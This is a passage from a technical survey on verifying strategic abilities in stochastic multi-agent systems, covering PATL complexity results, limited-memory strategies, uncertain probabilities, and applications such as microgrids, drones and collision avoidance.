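In 2023, Belardinelli and colleagues proved that checking PATL is Δ₂ᴾ-complete if the coalition uses deterministic memoryless strategies and the probabilities are exact. Their procedure guesses one action for each observation of each coalition member. After that, only the opponents have choices left, and merging them into one agent that sees the full state leaves an ordinary MDP. The procedure evaluates nested formulas from the innermost subformula outwards. The complexity is the same as for ATL, which has no probabilities, so randomness in the environment does not make the worst case harder.

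Guessing does not work for randomised strategies, because there are infinitely many of them. But randomising can be essential for agents without memory. *Verification of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems with Forgetful Strategies* (Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues, 2024) describes a forest with four zones. Ann can protect one of the two eastern zones at a time, and Bob one of the two western zones. If each always protects the same zone, the attacker Carol can learn which two are unprotected and attack one of those every time. If Ann and Bob each choose by tossing a coin, every zone is protected half the time, so Carol's target is unprotected with probability 0.5 instead of 1.

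The 2024 paper checks randomised strategies by translating the problem into polynomial inequalities. Each variable is the probability of one action in one state, and equations force an agent to use the same probabilities in states that look the same to it. The coalition can succeed exactly when some values of its variables work for all values of the opponents' variables. The printed formula fixes the coalition's success probabilities before the opponents choose, although these probabilities depend on the opponents' choices. Moving them after those choices repairs the formula without changing the result.

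This approach takes exponential time in the worst case. The best known lower bound is Δ₂ᴾ, so the problem's exact complexity is unknown. For more general temporal goals, such as visiting two places repeatedly, the 2024 paper solves the deterministic case and leaves the randomised one open.

Both papers evaluate a formula in the system's actual state. In the room with the exit on the left, "the robot can get out in one step with probability 1" is therefore true because going left works, even though the robot cannot know this. The 2024 paper also covers a stricter version, with the same complexity bounds, in which one strategy must work from every state the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. Berthon and colleagues use the first version, which is harmless if an agent's starting state is known. In a nested formula, however, the inner claim may be about a state the agent cannot recognise.

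### Strategies as finite automata

Berthon and colleagues allow limited memory by representing a strategy as a finite automaton with b memory states. The first observation determines the initial memory state. At every step, the memory state and the current observation determine the agent's action and the next memory state. In a randomised strategy, each of these choices can be random. A memoryless strategy is the special case b = 1.

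The usual alternative is to let the agent recall its last k observations. Berthon and colleagues show with a two-colour example that automata can do more. The system first enters a blue or a red state, each with probability 0.5, and then moves to a waiting state. At every step it stays there with probability 0.5 and otherwise moves to a final choice, where the agent picks blue or red forever. The goal is that any colour seen once appears infinitely often, so the agent has to pick the colour it saw at the start.

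An automaton with two memory states, one for each colour, achieves this with probability 1. An agent that recalls only its last k observations forgets the colour if the wait is too long, and must then guess. Its best success probability is 1 − 1/2^(k−1), which is 0.75 for k = 3 and 0.998 for k = 10. Recalling ten observations works almost as well as the automaton here because the waits are short. If the system stayed in the waiting state with probability 0.99 per step, the success probability for k = 10 would be only about 0.54.

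The goal in this example is not a PATL formula, because PATL allows only one temporal operator for each coalition. The agent in the example sees the full state, so it would not need memory for a PATL goal such as reaching a target. But the same difference appears for reaching a target if the state records the first colour and the agent cannot see that colour while waiting.

The result compares all finite automata with recall of the last k observations, for all finite values of k. An automaton with k memory states cannot always replace that recall. An automaton with two memory states can remember a colour forever, but not which of ten possible observations came last. With ten possible observations, recalling the last four takes up to 1,000 memory states.

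### Three kinds of perturbation

Berthon and colleagues combine these strategies with three ways of describing uncertain probabilities:

- **Independent errors.** Every transition probability may differ from its nominal value by up to ε, separately from the others. This gives an interval game in which all margins are equal.
- **A fixed number of shared parameters.** Transition probabilities are formulas in a few unknown quantities, like the x in the river example. The number of unknowns may not grow with the model, which suits a system with a few uncertain components.
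- **Any number of shared parameters.** The formulas are of the same kind, but a larger model may have more unknowns.

Strictly speaking, independent errors also involve many unknowns, one for each transition. They are easier to handle because the uncertainty set is rectangular.

### Upper bounds on the cost

The results for these perturbations involve Σ₂ᴾ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. This class contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time with the help of an NP solver. It includes NP and Δ₂ᴾ.

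The theory of the reals concerns statements built from polynomial inequalities, such as "for every x there is a y with y² > x". Its levels are defined by how often "there exist" and "for all" alternate. A problem at the third level, Σ₃ᴿ, reduces to a statement of the form "there exist real numbers such that for all others there exist still others that satisfy these inequalities". A known algorithm decides such statements in exponential time when the number of alternations is fixed.

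Berthon and colleagues prove the following upper bounds:

| Perturbation | Check with the coalition's strategy fixed | All of PATL | Coalition strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | P | Σ₂ᴾ | deterministic |
| Fixed number of shared parameters | both NP and coNP | Σ₂ᴾ | deterministic |
| Any number of shared parameters | one "for all" over the reals | Σ₃ᴿ | randomised allowed |

For deterministic strategies, the procedure first guesses an automaton for each coalition member, which has a short description if b is small. Fixing these automata leaves a model in which only the opponents choose, and they see the full state. The procedure then checks that the coalition reaches its goal with the required probability for all opponent strategies and all perturbations. If the errors are independent, the perturbations can be treated as opponents' choices, and the check takes polynomial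 time. With shared parameters, the check involves solving polynomial inequalities, which is easier if the number of parameters is fixed.

Checking a formula with a single coalition operator is therefore in NP. For nested formulas, the procedure also guesses which subformulas are true and uses an NP solver to check the guesses, which places the problem in Σ₂ᴾ.

When strategies are randomised and there can be any number of parameters, the proof expresses the whole problem as a statement about real numbers. A subformula is true if some coalition strategy works for all perturbations and opponents, and false if every coalition strategy can be defeated by some perturbation and opponent reply. Combining these two conditions produces the third level.

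These results are upper bounds, so the problems may be easier than their classifications in the table. Berthon and colleagues leave matching lower bounds open. They tried to prove that the problem is Σ₂ᴾ-hard when errors are independent, but the attempts failed because an opponent who sees the full state can make inconsistent choices in different parts of the game.

Earlier work seems to settle the two deterministic cases. Exact probabilities are the special case ε = 0, or no parameters at all, so the problem is at least as hard as the Δ₂ᴾ-complete problem from 2023. It is also no harder, because the procedure can evaluate subformulas from the inside outwards, calling the NP solver for each subformula and state, instead of guessing which subformulas are true. Both cases would then be Δ₂ᴾ-complete, so limited memory and uncertain probabilities would not move the problem into a harder class.

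The search can still be enormous. With ten observations and three actions, one agent has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 deterministic memoryless strategies. With four memory states, the initial one fixed, it has 12⁴⁰ deterministic strategies, or about 10⁴³. A good solver may avoid most of this search, but Berthon and colleagues have not implemented their method, so there are no run times. The software by He and Parker handles uncertain probabilities but assumes that agents observe the full state. For a single agent with partial observation, Berthon and colleagues point to earlier methods that use convex optimisation to find robust strategies with limited memory.

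Checking a given strategy is much easier than finding one. Berthon and colleagues leave computing the largest perturbation that a strategy can withstand to future work, but their results almost solve this problem when errors are independent and the goal is to reach a target. Checking a strategy's guarantee for a given perturbation size ε takes polynomial time, and a guarantee that fails for one ε also fails for every larger one. Binary search can therefore approximate the largest ε that the strategy can withstand to the desired precision.

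### Which guarantee the proofs establish

Berthon and colleagues' definition allows the coalition to use a different strategy in each possible model, but their stated aim suggests a single strategy for all models, and their procedure guesses only one. When agents see only part of the state, the difference between using one strategy and using several can matter even if the errors are independent.

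Suppose the robot has one attempt and starts in the room with the exit on the left with probability p, which is known only to lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Going left then succeeds with probability p and going right with probability 1 − p, like actions a and b in the earlier example. If the required probability is 0.5, the formula is therefore true under the definition, but the procedure would return "no" because no deterministic strategy guarantees more than 0.4.

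A coin toss guarantees 0.5 here, but randomising does not always close the gap. Suppose the robot has no memory and must move the right way twice in a row, with a wrong move ending the attempt. Tossing a coin at each step then guarantees only 0.25. Always going left guarantees 0.4, which is the best possible without memory, while a robot that knows p can still achieve at least 0.5. One bit of memory would help, because the robot could toss a coin once and go the same way both times.

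The appendix proofs consistently use one coalition strategy for all transition probabilities. In both deterministic cases, Berthon and colleagues guess and fix the coalition's strategy before they consider the perturbations. In the proof for any number of parameters, the quantifiers follow the order "there is a coalition strategy such that for all transition probabilities and all opponent strategies". The complexity bounds therefore apply to the same kind of guarantee that He and Parker use.

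Under the definition as written, the problem is still decidable because it too can be expressed as a statement about real numbers, but the paper's complexity bounds do not cover it. For a formula without negation, a "yes" from the procedure is also correct under the definition.

Negated formulas are more problematic. Suppose an attacker's only attack succeeds with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and the requirement is that the attacker cannot succeed with probability 0.2 or more. Under the definition, this requirement is false, because the attack's success probability is at least 0.2 in some models. In the appendix, a negated formula is true if every strategy fails in at least one model. The attack fails in the model where its success probability is 0.1, so the procedure would accept the requirement. To verify such a security claim, a checker has to use the transition probabilities that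 most favor the attacker, as when calculating upper bounds.

### Splitting a large system

Partial observation often arises because each agent knows only its own part of the system. The full model grows quickly as agents are added, since ten agents with ten local states each can have ten billion joint states. Assume-guarantee verification tries to avoid building this model by checking each agent against a simplified description of its surroundings. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Abilities in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Mikulski, 2025) extends this method to PATL with partial observation, assuming exact probabilities and deterministic coalition strategies.

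The difficulty is combining the agents' separate success probabilities, since multiplying them can be wrong. For example, if a fair coin decides which of two agents reaches its goal, each succeeds with probability 0.5, but they never both succeed.

Jamroga and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which each of two agents can guarantee its own goal with probability 0.9 although no run reaches both goals. This is impossible under PATL's definition, because each agent's strategy has to work whatever the other does, so both can use their strategies at once. Each goal then fails with probability at most 0.1, so both succeed with probability at least 0.8. Adding up the failure probabilities is valid for more agents too, but the resulting bound soon becomes too weak to be useful. For twenty agents that each guarantee 0.95, it gives a joint guarantee of 0.

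Jamroga and colleagues avoid combining probabilities. Their most practical rule has three steps:

1. For each coalition member, find a strategy that achieves a local goal in every possible run, assuming that the agents around it behave in a certain way.
2. Check that those agents do behave in that way.
3. Fix the strategies found in the first step and check that the whole system meets the coalition's goal with the required probability.

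The third step still involves the whole system, but the coalition has no choices left, so the check takes much less computation than searching for strategies. Existing assume-guarantee methods for systems without strategic choices can split this check further. The rule also works for agents with unlimited memory, so it can prove some claims in the undecidable case, but it may fail to prove a true claim. A variant that lets groups of coalition members plan together can prove every true claim if someone finds the right groups and assumptions, but in the worst case the only suitable group is the whole coalition. The engineer must choose the assumptions and local goals, and the paper does not test the rules on a case study.

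The rule could probably be extended to estimated probabilities. Its first two steps depend only on which transitions are possible, so their results hold in every model with the same support. The third step uses the probabilities and has the same form as the check that Berthon and colleagues perform after fixing the coalition's strategy. For a goal such as reaching a target, a checker could replace each exact probability in that step with an interval and obtain a guarantee for all models in the uncertainty set.

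## Autonomous controllers and cyber-physical infrastructure

A guarantee for a working multi-agent system needs a model in which the other agents can choose freely, and transition probabilities that come from observations. Each of the following applications has at most one of the two:

| Application | Who can choose | Source of the uncertain probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion detection | defender and attacker | assumed margin of ±0.01 |
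| Radio user and jammer | both | assumed margin of ±0.01 |
| Two robots crossing a grid | both robots | assumed margin of ±0.01 |
| Household energy demand | up to seven households | none, all values treated as exact |
| Energy-sharing buildings | the buildings | none, a formula without a numerical model |
| Drone in turbulence | the drone | sampled noise |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | one aircraft | sampled flights |
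| Camera-based control | nobody, the controller is fixed | confidence intervals from data |
| Continuous system with unknown equations | one controller | sampled transitions |

### Intrusion detection

In the intrusion-detection game of He and Parker, a defender sets the detection policy and an attacker tries to get past it. Each has two actions per round, and the defender wants the expected total cost after the last round to be as low as possible. He and Parker plotted the value once with nature against the players and once with nature on the defender's side, which gives a band around the exact value. With the same margin of ±0.01 as in most of their benchmarks, the costs are:

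| Rounds | Cost with exact probabilities | Published cost with intervals | Estimated cost at the other edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14.58 | 14.23 | 14.9 |
| 50 | 29.99 | 29.24 | 30.7 |
| 100 | 60.80 | 59.25 | 62.4 |

Like the robot's travel costs, the published interval costs are probably based on the most favorable probabilities within the intervals. For such small margins, the least favorable probabilities should raise the cost by about as much as the most favorable ones lower it. The last column uses this to estimate what the defender can guarantee. A defender with a budget of 14.7 for 25 rounds would pass the check with exact probabilities but fail it with the least favorable ones.

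The cost changes by up to about 2.5% in either direction, whatever the number of rounds. In absolute terms, the width of this range roughly doubles when the number of rounds doubles, whereas under the general error formula for rewards it would quadruple. The formula probably overestimates the error here because what happens in one round has little effect on the costs many rounds later.

He and Parker suggest that such a band can be read as a confidence interval. That is correct only if the margins come from data, because an assumed ±0.01 has no confidence level. The game has three states per round and four joint actions in each, so at most twelve distributions need estimating if they stay the same in every round. If each has two outcomes, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of ±0.01 at 95% confidence across all twelve with about 31,000 records of every joint action in every state. With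 1,000 records each, the margin would be ±0.056, and the band for 25 rounds would run from roughly 12.6 to 16.5. Logs from normal operation contain few attacks, so an operator would probably have to stage most of the required attacks on a test network.

The radio-jamming benchmark is easier to interpret because the user maximises the expected number of messages that get through. Over 12 time slots, this number falls from 6.33 to 6.11. The lower figure holds for every model within the assumed margin.

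### Energy-sharing buildings and an attacker

Berthon and colleagues describe a group of green buildings that share energy. Each building knows its own reserves and its users' preferences but not those of the others. The requirement is

⟨⟨C⟩⟩ P≥0.8 [ G ¬energyLow ]

where G means "always" and *energyLow* is true if any building in the coalition C runs low. The uncertain probabilities would describe the efficiency of solar panels and errors in the forecast of heating demand. Berthon and colleagues give no states, numbers or results for this scenario. It illustrates what their logic can express, whereas He and Parker's games are experiments, though with made-up margins.

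An engineer would need to add a time limit to the formula before checking it. Suppose that, whatever the coalition does, there is at least a 0.1% chance each day that some building runs low. The probability that no building ever runs low is then at most 0.69 over one year, 0.03 over ten years and 0 over an unlimited period, so the requirement fails in any realistic model. With a one-year limit, it would be achievable if the daily risk stayed below about 0.06%. Berthon and colleagues' version of PATL has no operators with time limits, so the engineer would have to add a day counter to the model's state.

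An uncertainty set can exclude the true model if it is built around the assumption that events are independent. Suppose two buildings each have a power shortage on 10% of days, and sharing can cover one shortage but not two. If the shortages are independent, both occur on 1% of days. If the same clouds cause both, they may coincide on up to 10% of days. A margin of 5 percentage points around 1% does not include that case, so a guarantee verified for every model within the margin may not hold for the actual buildings.

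Berthon and colleagues' second formula is about security:

¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩ P≥0.2 [ F (access ∧ ¬securityCheck) ]

Suppose a system must satisfy the requirement that attacker a has no strategy that gains unauthorised access with probability at least 0.2. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.01, is detected with probability 0.05, and otherwise lets the attacker try again. The attacker then eventually succeeds with probability 0.01/0.06 ≈ 0.17, which meets the requirement. But if both probabilities may be off by 0.005, success could have probability 0.015 and detection 0.045, which raises the attacker's overall chance to 0.015/0.06 = 0.25. To detect this violation, the checker has to use the probabilities that favour the attacker, as with other negated formulas.

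The formula also rules out only the strategies that the logic allows the attacking coalition, and two of Berthon and colleagues' three main results allow only deterministic strategies with limited memory. For example, an attacker has one attempt to enter a building with two doors and one guard. For every deterministic choice of door, there is a guard strategy that blocks it, so the formula is true. But an attacker who tosses a coin to choose a door gets in half the time, whatever the guard does.

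A safer specification puts the defender inside the brackets and requires that it can prevent unauthorised access with probability above 0.8. The defender must then commit to one strategy, while the attacker may randomise and remember everything. This requirement correctly fails when there are two doors and one guard.

### Households that ignore the protocol

The microgrid study described by Parker is the clearest case in which a game analysis changed a design. A microgrid is a small local electricity network. Under the study's protocol, households are supposed to wait for a random time before using power, to avoid peaks in demand. The analysis tests whether some households would do better by ignoring the protocol.

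The researchers let a coalition of households choose freely while the others followed the protocol, and computed the highest reward per household that the coalition could obtain. They did this for different coalition sizes in networks of up to seven households, with models of up to about six million states. They found that a household had an incentive to deviate alone, but when they added a penalty for deviating and checked the protocol again, the incentive disappeared.

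They treated the probabilities as exact. Household demand is probably the most uncertain part of such a model, and smart meters could supply data on it. A robust version would have to show that deviating brings no gain at any plausible level of demand. Computing separate ranges for the two rewards would be too pessimistic, because the same demand affects both. The checker should instead find the largest gain from deviating in any single model, as the deviation filter for robust equilibria is meant to do.

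Berthon and colleagues also mention a 2014 study in which Puggelli and colleagues computed risk-limiting strategies for renewable-energy pricing. Its uncertainty sets are ellipsoids, which allow a large error in one probability only if the errors in the others are small. However, the model is an MDP, which has a single decision-maker, so the behaviour of everyone else in the market has to be part of the probabilities. Those probabilities could be wrong if a competitor reacts to the new prices.

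### Single robots, drones and aircraft

Controllers computed by model checkers already run on real machines. Parker reports that mobile robots have operated autonomously for hundreds of hours in offices and care homes, using a program that converts the optimal strategy of an MDP into navigation commands. Computed strategies also outperformed hand-designed ones for underwater vehicles that collect data from sensor networks.

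These models have one agent and, as Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe, treat the people around it as part of the randomness. This is reasonable for a slow robot among people who mostly ignore it. The hours of operation show that the strategies are usable, but not that the computed probabilities are correct. Testing a predicted success rate of 95% would require counting trips and failures.

In Parker's drone example, the drone flies through turbulence whose distribution is unknown. The researchers divide the space of possible positions and speeds into regions, estimate the transition probabilities from a finite number of noise samples, and solve the resulting interval MDP. A single-agent model is sufficient here because turbulence does not react to the drone's strategy.

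Aircraft collision avoidance is less clear-cut because another pilot is involved. The model Parker describes has one parameter for how pilots respond and another for navigation errors, and both vary from flight to flight. The learning algorithm samples flights under several parameter values and searches for a strategy that performs well for most unseen values. The guarantee gives a performance level and bounds the risk that a new flight falls below it.

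Suppose a fixed strategy avoids a collision with probability at least 0.99 in each of 59 independently sampled environments. If the probability were lower in more than 5% of all environments, the chance that the sample included none of them would be below 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048. So with 95% confidence, the strategy achieves 0.99 in at least 95% of environments. In practice, the probability in each environment is also estimated, so the 5% allowance for error must also cover mistakes in those estimates. The result also assumes that future pilots behave like the sampled ones, which may stop being true once pilots get used to the new system.

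For vehicles that steer by camera, the uncertain probabilities describe how often the vision software misjudges the scene. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds an interval model of the whole control loop, including these errors, and verifies its safety. The guarantee combines a confidence level with a safety probability. For example, it might be that, with 95% confidence over the data, the vehicle stays on the track with probability at least 0.9.

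The method then checks whether the model is still valid where the vehicle will operate, because vision errors depend on light and weather. An interval computed from data collected on sunny days can be very narrow and still exclude the error rate in fog. Counting each video frame as a separate observation would also overstate the amount of data, since software that misreads a dark stretch of road will probably do so in many consecutive frames.

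### Two robots on one grid

The robot benchmark by He and Parker has two decision-makers, robots that start in opposite corners of a grid and must each reach the other's corner without a collision. Obstacles appear at random. Parker reports that on a 10 × 10 grid, the robots reach their goals in time more often when they follow a jointly computed equilibrium than when their strategies are computed one after the other.

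With margins of ±0.01 on the transition probabilities, a designer would gain far more from relaxing one robot's deadline than from measuring the probabilities more precisely. On the grid of size 8, when both robots have 8 steps, their success probabilities add up to 0.92 with exact transition probabilities and 0.84 with intervals. Giving one robot two extra steps raises these totals to 1.87 and 1.82, presumably because it can let the other pass.

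When the objective of each of the two robots is instead to minimise its own expected travel time, a margin of one percentage point is enough to prevent the program from finding a robust equilibrium. A fleet operator could then accept a larger ε or impose a right-of-way rule.

The benchmark also limits how much uncertainty one can study. In He and Parker's experiment with different margins, every margin must be below 0.05, probably because the smallest probability in the model is 0.05 and every lower bound has to be positive. Hoeffding's interval for 500 samples at 95% confidence is ±0.061, which would already be too wide to use around every probability.

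### Cutting a continuous system into regions

A drone's state consists of real numbers such as altitude and speed, so the drone has infinitely many possible states. To apply the methods for finite models, engineers divide the state space into regions and treat each region as one state. The probability of moving from region i to region j under an action depends on where in region i the drone is. The interval for this transition therefore runs from the lowest to the highest probability over all points in region i.

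Suppose a drone holds its altitude except when gusts move it up or down by as much as 1 m, with all displacements equally likely. From altitude x in the region from 10 to 11 m, the chance of ending up in the region from 11 to 12 m is (x − 10)/2. This chance is 0 at the bottom of the lower region and 0.5 at the top, so the interval for the transition probability between the regions is 0 to 0.5, even though the distribution of gusts is known exactly.

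Collecting data without allowing for this variation gives the wrong interval. If 1,000 recorded steps start at random altitudes in the lower region, about a quarter of them will end in the upper one. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.21 to 0.29. This interval is valid for the average over the region, but a drone that always enters the region near the top has a probability close to 0.5 of ending in the upper one. Collecting more samples does not help, because it only narrows the interval around the average.

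Smaller regions help because the transition probabilities vary less within them. In a slice 0.1 m high, for example, the chance of reaching the 11 to 12 m region varies by only 0.05. Choosing the region size requires a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the transition probabilities change with the state.

Zhang and Soudjani (2025), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, estimate all of this from samples, without knowing the system's equations:

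1. They start the system in states chosen uniformly at random and record the next state each time.
2. They estimate the probability density of the next state for every current state. The estimate at a given point is a weighted average of the observations, in which nearby ones count more. A number called the bandwidth determines how quickly the weights fall with distance.
3. They find the steepest slope of the estimated density, which gives the Lipschitz constant, and choose the size of the regions accordingly.
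4. They compute the lowest and highest transition probabilities for each region and solve the resulting interval MDP.

Their running example is a system with two variables that has to reach a destination within a time limit without entering a forbidden area. They prove that the error in the transition probabilities shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(3 + d)), where n is the number of samples and d the number of state variables. An earlier paper, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Unknown Stochastic Systems via Non-parametric Estimation*, had proved the same rate for the Lipschitz constant only. The number of samples needed to halve the error grows quickly with d:

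| State variables | Factor by which the data must grow to halve the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 32 |
| 3 | 64 |
| 6 | 512 |
| 12 | 32,768 |

Halving the estimation error for a single probability in a finite model always takes 4 times as much data, compared with 64 times for Zhang and Soudjani's method in three dimensions. Part of the difference arises because they use one bandwidth to estimate both the transition probabilities and the slope, and choose it so that the slope, which is harder to estimate, also converges. Their bounds would allow a rate of n^(−1/(2 + d)) for the transition probabilities alone, which would lower the factor from 64 to 32.

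The result is also weaker than the PAC guarantees for finite models because it omits terms that become negligible only as n grows without limit. To calculate the error for a given data set, an engineer would need bounds on the second and third derivatives of the unknown density. The samples must start from uniformly random states, which is easy in a simulator but difficult with a real aircraft.

### Adding agents to models learned from data

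In principle, the division into regions also works for games. Suppose the coalition's strategy depends only on the current region, while the opponents know the exact state. The interval for each joint action covers the transition probabilities from every point in the region, including the point where the opponents' choice harms the coalition most. A worst-case guarantee for the interval game therefore also holds for the continuous system.

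The practical difficulty is the size of the model. One drone has six state variables, three for position and three for velocity. Dividing each variable into ten intervals gives a million regions. Two drones have twelve variables and a trillion regions, while PRISM-games can solve concurrent games with about three million states. The last two rows of the table above show the effect on the data.

He and Parker's software would also reject many of the resulting models. In the altitude example, the interval has a lower bound of 0, but their method requires a positive lower bound for every possible transition.

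Parker's most recent work reduces the amount of data needed by splitting the model into components. In collision avoidance, one component could describe how the aircraft responds to a command and another how the other pilot reacts. If the two are independent, they can be estimated separately. With ten independent components of two outcomes each, this requires estimating ten two-outcome distributions instead of one distribution with 1,024 outcomes.

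Suppose the aircraft climbs as commanded with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95, and the other pilot independently reacts in time with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. The probability of both then lies between 0.51 and 0.76. The possible joint distributions are products, and a mixture of two products is usually not a product, so the resulting uncertainty set is not convex and finding its worst case is computationally hard. Parker and colleagues therefore replace it with sets whose worst case is easier to find. The simplest gives each combination of outcomes its own interval, like the 0.51 to 0.76 here. This is safe, but it allows some joint distributions that no pair of independent components could produce.

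Methods that estimate each component's transition probabilities separately have so far been applied to models with one decision-maker. They look promising for games whose probabilities are estimated from data, because vehicles and buildings often have separate dynamics that engineers can test one at a time. The engineers would still need evidence that the components are independent, since two aircraft in the same storm are not, and neither are two solar roofs under the same cloud.
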